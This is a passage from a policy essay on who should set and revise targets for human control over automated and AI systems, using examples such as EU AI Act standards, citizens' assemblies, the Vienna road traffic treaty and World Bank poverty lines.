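The EU divided the work differently for its AI Act. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explains that since 1985 many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. This saves lawmakers from agreeing on hundreds of numbers, and it works well for questions such as how easily a toy catches fire. But the AI Act also requires the remaining risk to people's fundamental rights to be "acceptable", and engineers can't measure acceptability. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that lawmakers expect the standards to clarify such requirements, but that the standards probably won't answer the hard legal and political questions.

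For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to find out who writes these standards. It searched online for people who said they belonged to the responsible committee and found 143. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. One unnamed participant described people from seven countries who made the same point and turned out to have the same line manager.

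The count is incomplete, because the committee doesn't publish its membership and some members may not mention their role online. But the Commission accepts that industry has a majority, and told the campaigners that this is a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. Companies know a lot about how their systems fail, but they also have a reason to prefer standards that are easy to meet. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements, and that a focus on process makes outcomes harder to enforce. That preference could help explain why the headings of the draft on human oversight include no minimum level of performance.

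The committee is subject to some checks. Seven non-voting Commission officials follow its work, and the Commission can refuse to endorse a finished standard that doesn't meet the law's requirements, but says it can't otherwise interfere in the technical content. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, points out that anyone in a member country can comment on a draft. A disability charity could therefore ask for a minimum catch rate, if it had someone with the time to read the draft. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a stronger remedy, in which the Commission would preside over the drafting of some digital standards. For human oversight, a simpler remedy would be for lawmakers to set the acceptable level of harm and leave the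 committee to design the test.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

AI companies can act faster than any committee, and they know the most about their own models. But a company that sets its own limit (goal independence) usually also chooses how to meet it (instrument independence) and has a large say in the audit. Anthropic, for example, chose its warning threshold for automated research, judged whether its models had crossed it and decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see.

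Competition also weakens such limits. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable for a single firm, but it lets the least careful company influence everyone else's limits, which is a good reason for a government to set a common minimum.

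A company can ask the public to help set the target. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. It later added a principle about respecting disability rights from the exercise to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The public had some influence, but Anthropic decided which rule to keep.

### What have citizens' assemblies achieved?

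A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen at random to reflect the wider population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland's is the best-known success. From 2016, 99 citizens and a chair considered the country's constitutional ban on most abortions, among other subjects. Of the members who voted, 64 percent wanted abortion to be available whatever the reason. A parliamentary committee then studied the proposals, and in 2018, 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the ban. But an assembly's agreement doesn't guarantee the public's. In 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care, subjects on which a later assembly had recommended changes. The government had altered that assembly's wording, so it is unclear whose proposal the voters disliked.

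In France, the government set the target itself, a cut in emissions of at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, and asked an assembly of 150 citizens for fair ways to reach it. They made 149 proposals in 2020, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to take forward all but three. In March 2021 the news site Reporterre counted only 10 percent as adopted. The government's count was much higher because it included partly adopted proposals. The citizens rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. The government had kept the value judgement for itself and given the citizens the part that needs the most technical knowledge, which made it easier for ministers to dismiss proposals as impractical.

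Several groups have since discussed AI:

| Group | Members | Main conclusion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | 11, chosen at random | Citizens should have a central role in governing AI | Advice only |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | About 1,500 in four countries | Chatbots may use past conversations if people know about it | Advice to one company |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60, chosen at random | Recommendations for the EU's approach to AI | Advice only |
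| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland | 40, chosen at random | 20 proposals on privacy, transparency and human control | Advice only |

The Swiss assembly comes closest to the subject of human control. The EPFL AI Center, at a university in Lausanne, organised it, starting from 7,000 random addresses supplied by the national statistics office. According to the center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a survey of 734 residents also informed the report, and the citizens put "meaningful human control" among their central principles. Like the diplomats who negotiate over weapons, they endorsed the phrase without setting a number. For an assembly to set one, someone has to offer it several levels and explain the trade-offs of each.

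More assemblies may follow. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent one in the UK. A permanent assembly could check what happened to its earlier recommendations, whereas the French citizens could do so only by meeting again.

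### Do citizens know enough?

Most people have never heard of a catch rate, so they may not be able to choose a sensible one without learning more. Experiments suggest that people can learn quickly and that learning changes their minds. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a weekend of briefings and small-group discussion, and compared them with a control group that stayed at home. On many of the most divisive proposals, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply for legal status roughly halved.

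This shows that people respond to evidence and to each other, but it doesn't show that they reach the right answer. The people who write the briefing could also steer the result. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's water experiment showed that people may choose a number closer to an old figure when they are given one, so a briefing that opens with "officials used to judge 90 percent of claims" might raise the level that citizens choose. The organisers could measure this by splitting the assembly at random, giving the old figure to only one half before a first vote, and comparing the results. If the halves chose very different levels, parliament would know not to rely much on the exact number.

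The objection also applies to politicians, few of whom are experts on software either. They rely on advisers, and citizens can do the same.

### Who draws the map and who chooses the route?

*Democratising planetary boundaries* (Pickering and Persson, 2019) proposes a division of labour that would suit human control. It responds to the complaint that planetary boundaries let scientists make political decisions, which is put bluntly in the title of the Breakthrough Institute's *Planetary Boundaries as Power Grab*. Some of the scientists had invited the complaint by imagining a global "referee" that would make sure countries respected the boundaries.

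Pickering and Persson start from another comparison, by the researchers Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch, in which experts are mapmakers and societies are navigators. The experts describe several routes and the risks of each, and society chooses one. Pickering and Persson add that experts may put up warning signs, which society can ignore, where they consider a risk unacceptable, as long as they are open about the values behind the warning.

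They therefore separate a planetary boundary, which scientists propose, from a planetary target, which governments negotiate. Rules on air pollution already work this way. Scientists estimate a "critical load" of pollution, and governments agree on a "target load" that may be stricter or looser, because they also consider cost and feasibility. When both numbers are public, anyone can see how far governments departed from the scientists' advice. The two groups should keep talking, because a debate about the target may reveal that people fear a risk the scientists had considered minor.

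The geographer Noel Castree would give scientists a smaller role. He wants them to set out what their findings imply for people with different values, without tying the findings to any one view of what society should do. This would protect them from the accusation that they are presenting politics as science. But a scientist who expects a disaster and only lists options may give people the impression that all the options are reasonable. Scientists can avoid this by openly warning of the disaster, while still leaving the choice to others.

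At the benefits agency, the experts' map could be a table. Suppose again that the software recommends 10,000 refusals a year, of which 500 are wrong, and that tests show how many of these officials catch when they have more time:

| Time per refusal | Catch rate | Wrongful refusals missed | Hours per year | Extra hours for each further refusal caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 60% | 200 | 1,000 | – |
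| 15 minutes | 80% | 100 | 2,500 | 15 |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 50 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 60 minutes | 95% | 25 | 10,000 | 200 |

With these invented figures, anybody can discuss what would otherwise be an obscure question about percentages. They can ask whether sparing one sick person a wrongful refusal is worth 15 hours of an official's time, or 50, or 200. People who would spend up to 30 hours should choose the 80 percent target, and people who would spend up to 100 should choose 90 percent. A fuller map would also include false alarms and delays. The experts could also warn, for example, that officials who work at the 60 percent level lose the skill to do better, and explain why they think that risk is too high.

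An assembly that includes claimants and taxpayers could then recommend a level. Parliament would vote on the recommendation and have to explain any departure from it. The agency would choose the means, such as hiring, training or better software.

The agency shouldn't choose the test errors. An independent auditor that reports to parliament, such as a national audit office, could draw them from successful appeals and from a random sample of old refusals that senior officials have rechecked. The software company should have to disclose the weaknesses it knows about, but it shouldn't mark the test. The auditor would run the test and publish the result.

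This process is slow. The Climate Change Committee published its advice on the latest carbon budget in February 2025, and Parliament approved the budget 16 months later. New software could change the agency's work in a month. The law could therefore let the auditor suspend automated refusals as soon as the catch rate falls below the minimum, without another vote.

### People without a vote

Some of the people affected by a target can't take part in choosing it. Pickering and Persson point out that a rise in global temperature from 1.5°C to 2°C would probably do more harm in poor countries than in rich ones, so the choice between these limits affects how much harm poor countries suffer. A European standard for human oversight could also shape the software that agencies buy in countries whose citizens had no part in writing the standard. Those agencies could set a higher minimum for their own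 officials, but they might struggle to meet it if the software's design makes errors hard to notice. Fortune (2023) published a proposal for a global assembly that would agree on the boundaries for AI and a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies wrote policies for their own countries. The EU has already run four multilingual panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens each, so the practical problems are manageable, but getting governments to act on the result would be harder.

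Later generations can't attend an assembly, but they have a particular interest in human control. Today's voters would enjoy the savings from delegation, while their successors might inherit officials who no longer know how to judge a claim. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba tried a partial solution by asking some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060. These residents gave more weight to long-term needs than residents who planned as themselves. An assembly on the agency's target could ask a few of its members to imagine living in 2060 and say what they would want to be able to correct.

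## When should a target for human control be revised?

A target for human control needs revising when its unit no longer measures the same thing, when researchers learn more about the harm the target is meant to prevent, or when technology changes what people can usefully do. But the people who revise a target may also want to make it easier to meet, particularly if they have just missed it. A rule about human control in road traffic law has already had to change, and the revision kept the rule's wording but changed what counts as meeting it.

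### The rule that every vehicle needs a driver

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty signed in Vienna, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and defines a driver as a person. Under the treaty, "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle", so the target for human control is in effect 100 percent.

By 2013, officials were debating whether this was compatible with modern driver-assistance systems. The carmakers' association OICA proposed new wording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013). Governments have since amended the treaty twice for automation:

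| In force | Provision | What satisfies the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Article 8 | A person who can control the vehicle at all times |
| 2016 | Article 8(5bis) | A driver whose assistance systems meet UN vehicle rules, or who can override them or switch them off |
| 2022 | Article 34 bis | An automated driving system that meets national rules and any applicable international ones |

Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy proposed the first change, whose text appears in *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2016) in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty gazette. The text joins two ways to comply with "or", so a driver's ability to override the system became only one of them.

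Article 34 bis went further, because under UNECE's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2020) the requirement to have a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a compliant automated system is driving. The seven governments that explained the amendment wrote that this approach "respects the Convention's substantive requirements". That description is generous, since a car with nobody in it can now meet a rule that every car must have a driver. An indicator of compliance with that rule could stay at 100 percent even if people stopped driving altogether. But the governments published the change and their reasons, and no country has to accept driverless cars just because another does.

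In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk, and manufacturers must keep monitoring it on the road. The standard of a competent driver could fall if people drive less and lose practice, unless regulators tie it to how well competent people drove in a particular year.

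If governments required a human driver only for safety, safer software is a good reason to drop the requirement. If they also wanted a person to be able to stop the car, a standard for how well the software drives doesn't replace that ability.

### When the unit changes

In 2015, the UN set the goal of ending extreme poverty by 2030, as Giles recounts in *Why were 125 million people just added to last year’s extreme poverty*. The threshold was then $1.25 a day. It later rose to $1.90, then $2.15, and then $3.00 in June 2025.

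The World Bank updates its international poverty line when it gets new data on what money buys in different countries. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains that the bank converts the poorest countries' own poverty lines into a common currency and takes the median. In 2025 the median of 23 countries was Burkina Faso's line, $3.04, which the bank rounded to $3.00.

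The poverty line rose by about 40 percent, much more than the change in price units alone would explain, because poor countries had improved their surveys and raised their own lines. Together with new survey data, the update raised the estimate of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, although people's living conditions had not changed.

The bank also recalculated poverty rates for earlier years. The revision raised the rate for 1990 by 6 percentage points but the rate for 2022 by only 1.5, so the estimated number of people who had escaped extreme poverty between those years rose from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion. Comparing the old rate for 1990 with the new rate for 2022 would have shown less progress than either series does.

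The benefits agency could run into a similar problem. Suppose its officials check eligibility on 8,000 of 10,000 claims, and the agency counts each claim as one decision. New software then records four decisions per claim: eligibility, amount, starting date and next review. The officials' work hasn't changed, but their share has dropped from 80 percent to 20 because they now judge 8,000 of 40,000 decisions. The agency could keep counting claims or restate the target as 20 percent of the decisions now recorded. Changing only the unit should not affect whether any past year met the target. If it does, something else has changed too and needs its own justification.

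### When the evidence changes

In 2021 the World Health Organization halved its guideline for fine particles in the air, from a yearly average of 10 micrograms per cubic metre to 5. WHO (2021) sets such levels at the lowest exposure for which there is evidence of harm, and studies in countries with fairly clean air had found harm at much lower levels than researchers had examined before. A city with 8 micrograms went from meeting the guideline to missing it by 3, though its air had not changed. The OECD had used 10 as its end value in 2019, so the distances it measured from that value would also grow under the new guideline.

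WHO relaxed its daily guideline for sulphur dioxide from 20 to 40 micrograms, according to a comparison it prepared for the press (WHO, 2021). This is some evidence that WHO was following the research and not just choosing stricter numbers. WHO also kept 10 micrograms of fine particles as the last of four interim targets for polluted countries, so they can still measure their progress towards that level.

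But more than 15 years passed between the two editions, and the update itself took five years. If the benefits agency learned that wrongful refusals were making people homeless, it should not wait that long to raise its minimum catch rate.

### When software outperforms its reviewers

A rule that a person must approve every output makes sense while people can improve the software's work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested whether they still can by giving more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks, such as evaluating a vendor's contract. Each person worked with one of 13 AI models, chosen at random, or without AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if experienced professionals graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

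For analytical and writing tasks, the graders also marked what the models produced alone:

| Who did the work | Typical grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5–6, with the best above 6 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

People improved on the weaker models, but with the strongest models they did worse than the models alone. Merali concludes that participants "actively degrade" good output. The trial doesn't quite show this, because participants worked with a chatbot rather than being given a finished answer to approve. Some may have spoiled a good draft, but others may never have seen one because they asked the wrong question. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a summary on LessWrong, Merali says the mechanism is unknown. One reader objects there that the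 flat result for people with AI is sensitive to two outliers.

The trial also measured average quality, not whether people catch rare, serious mistakes. A model that usually scores a 6 might occasionally recommend something disastrous that a reviewer would stop. The result justifies testing rules on human approval again, but not abolishing them.

The agency could calculate when its own review stops helping. As in the formula for the override rate, *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Review removes *e* × *c* errors per recommendation and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. If all errors are equally bad, it does more good than harm only when

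*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*).

If officials catch 80 percent of wrong refusals and overturn 2 percent of correct ones, their review reduces total errors only when more than 2.4 percent of the software's recommended refusals are wrong. Suppose the software improves until only 100 of its 10,000 recommended refusals are wrong. Officials would correct 80 of those but overturn 198 correct ones, raising total errors from 100 to 218.

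The answer changes if a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful payment. The 80 corrections then outweigh the 198 new mistakes, and the break-even point drops to about 0.25 percent. Someone therefore has to decide how bad each mistake is before the agency can tell whether its approval rule is out of date. Even if the rule is out of date, the agency could stop reviewing every refusal but still keep appeals and give officials enough practice to keep their skill.

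### Honest revision or a lower bar?

Suppose an agency has a target of 80 percent, reaches 60, and announces that better software has made 60 enough. This could be true, but it is hard to know whether the agency would have said the same if it had reached 85.

A reason for revising a target is more convincing if the agency wrote it down before seeing the result than if it published it afterwards. The reason should also determine the size of the change. "Better software" could justify a target of 60, 50 or 40 percent equally well, while a measured error rate below a published break-even point justifies a specific change.

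Whether a revision is justified doesn't depend only on whether it makes the target harder or easier to meet. The World Bank's new poverty line made its goal harder to reach, since the Bank now expects 9 percent of people to be in extreme poverty in 2030 against an unchanged goal of 3 percent or less. But the new line also increased the past progress the Bank can report. The EU's delay of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems made compliance easier for companies, but the standards bodies had missed their deadlines and companies were still waiting for standards to follow.

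### What safeguards cost

Fixed review dates prevent an agency from choosing to reconsider its target just after a failure. Canada, for example, reviews its inflation target every five years. But in the example above, if the software passed the break-even point just after a review, waiting five years for the next one would add about 590 errors (118 a year). The agency could avoid this by allowing an early review under published conditions, such as two independent tests in a row below the break-even point. The UN's new driving rules may get more continuous attention, since according to GlobalAutoRegs, a working group's proposed mandate is to keep their suitability under review.

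The best way to tell an honest revision from an excuse is to publish, before the data arrive, the reasons that would justify changing the target. Researchers do something similar when they register a trial in advance. An entry by Merali in a public registry, apparently for the same project, lists sixteen models and five professions, while the paper covers thirteen and three. There may be a good explanation for the difference, and readers know to ask for it because the entry is public. But nobody can foresee every good reason to change a target. If an unforeseen reason arose, the agency could use a new target for up to a year, after which the old one would return unless parliament voted for the new one.

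Reporting the old target beside the new one takes less work, and it is what the DHS Program advised for child growth charts and what the World Bank does by keeping its figures for the $2.15 line available. This works only while someone still collects the old data. India's household surveys used to ask what people had consumed in the past 30 days, but newer ones ask about the past week for perishable food and the past year for some occasional purchases. The 2011–12 survey used both methods, which let the World Bank compare them. The agency should likewise use its old and new methods together for at least one year. It should also say in advance which figure decides whether it has met its target, or it will be tempted to quote the better one.

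Loosening a target for human control should require stronger evidence than tightening it, because people may find it hard to regain control they give up. The Vienna treaty has no such requirement. The United Nations' *Acceptance of Amendments to Articles 25 bis and 32* (2024) shows that an amendment counts as accepted if no country rejects it within twelve months, so governments can loosen the treaty by staying silent.

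This safeguard is also the most rigid. A target that is too strict would stay in place longer, and politicians might hesitate to tighten a target if they knew they could not easily loosen it again. The agency could reduce both problems by requiring stronger evidence for loosening instead of a longer procedure. For example, its auditor could temporarily raise the minimum catch rate without a vote, while lowering it would require an independent test and parliament's approval.

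### Should a target describe a function or a share?

A target such as "a person approves 80 percent of decisions" can go out of date when software splits decisions into smaller ones, handles far more of them or outperforms the people who approve them. A target that describes what human control should achieve, such as "errors are caught and can be reversed", should usually last longer because it would still make sense after all of these changes.

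The Vienna treaty complicates this argument because it already named a function, being "able to control" a vehicle. It also said who had to perform that function, and that requirement went out of date. Road safety rules can leave open who does the driving, but a target for human control has to mention people. Otherwise, a second AI system could meet the target by catching and reversing the first one's errors without any person knowing. The target should preferably give people a role that will still matter when software is very accurate. "People can discover a harmful error and have it reversed" is more likely to last than "people approve every output".

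Functional wording is less clear, though. A police officer can check whether a car has a driver by looking through the window, but compliance with the new UN rules is much harder to check. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, says the rules set no quantitative performance requirements, whereas US vehicle standards must be specific and objective. A manufacturer instead submits a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk isn't unreasonable. Two regulators could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions.

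A functional measure can also be too generous. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of AI-assisted social science, counts it as a success when the lead researcher detects a design flaw and refuses to approve publication. This fits the system's purpose of keeping unreliable claims from being published, but like the catch rate, the measure needs a limit on false alarms.

Parliament could state the function of human control in the law and put the numerical targets in a schedule that is easier to amend. The law would require that people be able to discover and reverse harmful errors. The schedule might require officials to catch 80 percent of planted errors and hear every disputed refusal within a month. When the targets went out of date, parliament could judge new ones by whether they served the function. Article 34 bis is similar in that it refers to technical rules that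 governments can change without amending the treaty. It also shows the risk that a later provision can declare the function fulfilled when no person performs it. The law could prevent this by stating that an error counts as reversible only if a named official has the power to reverse it.
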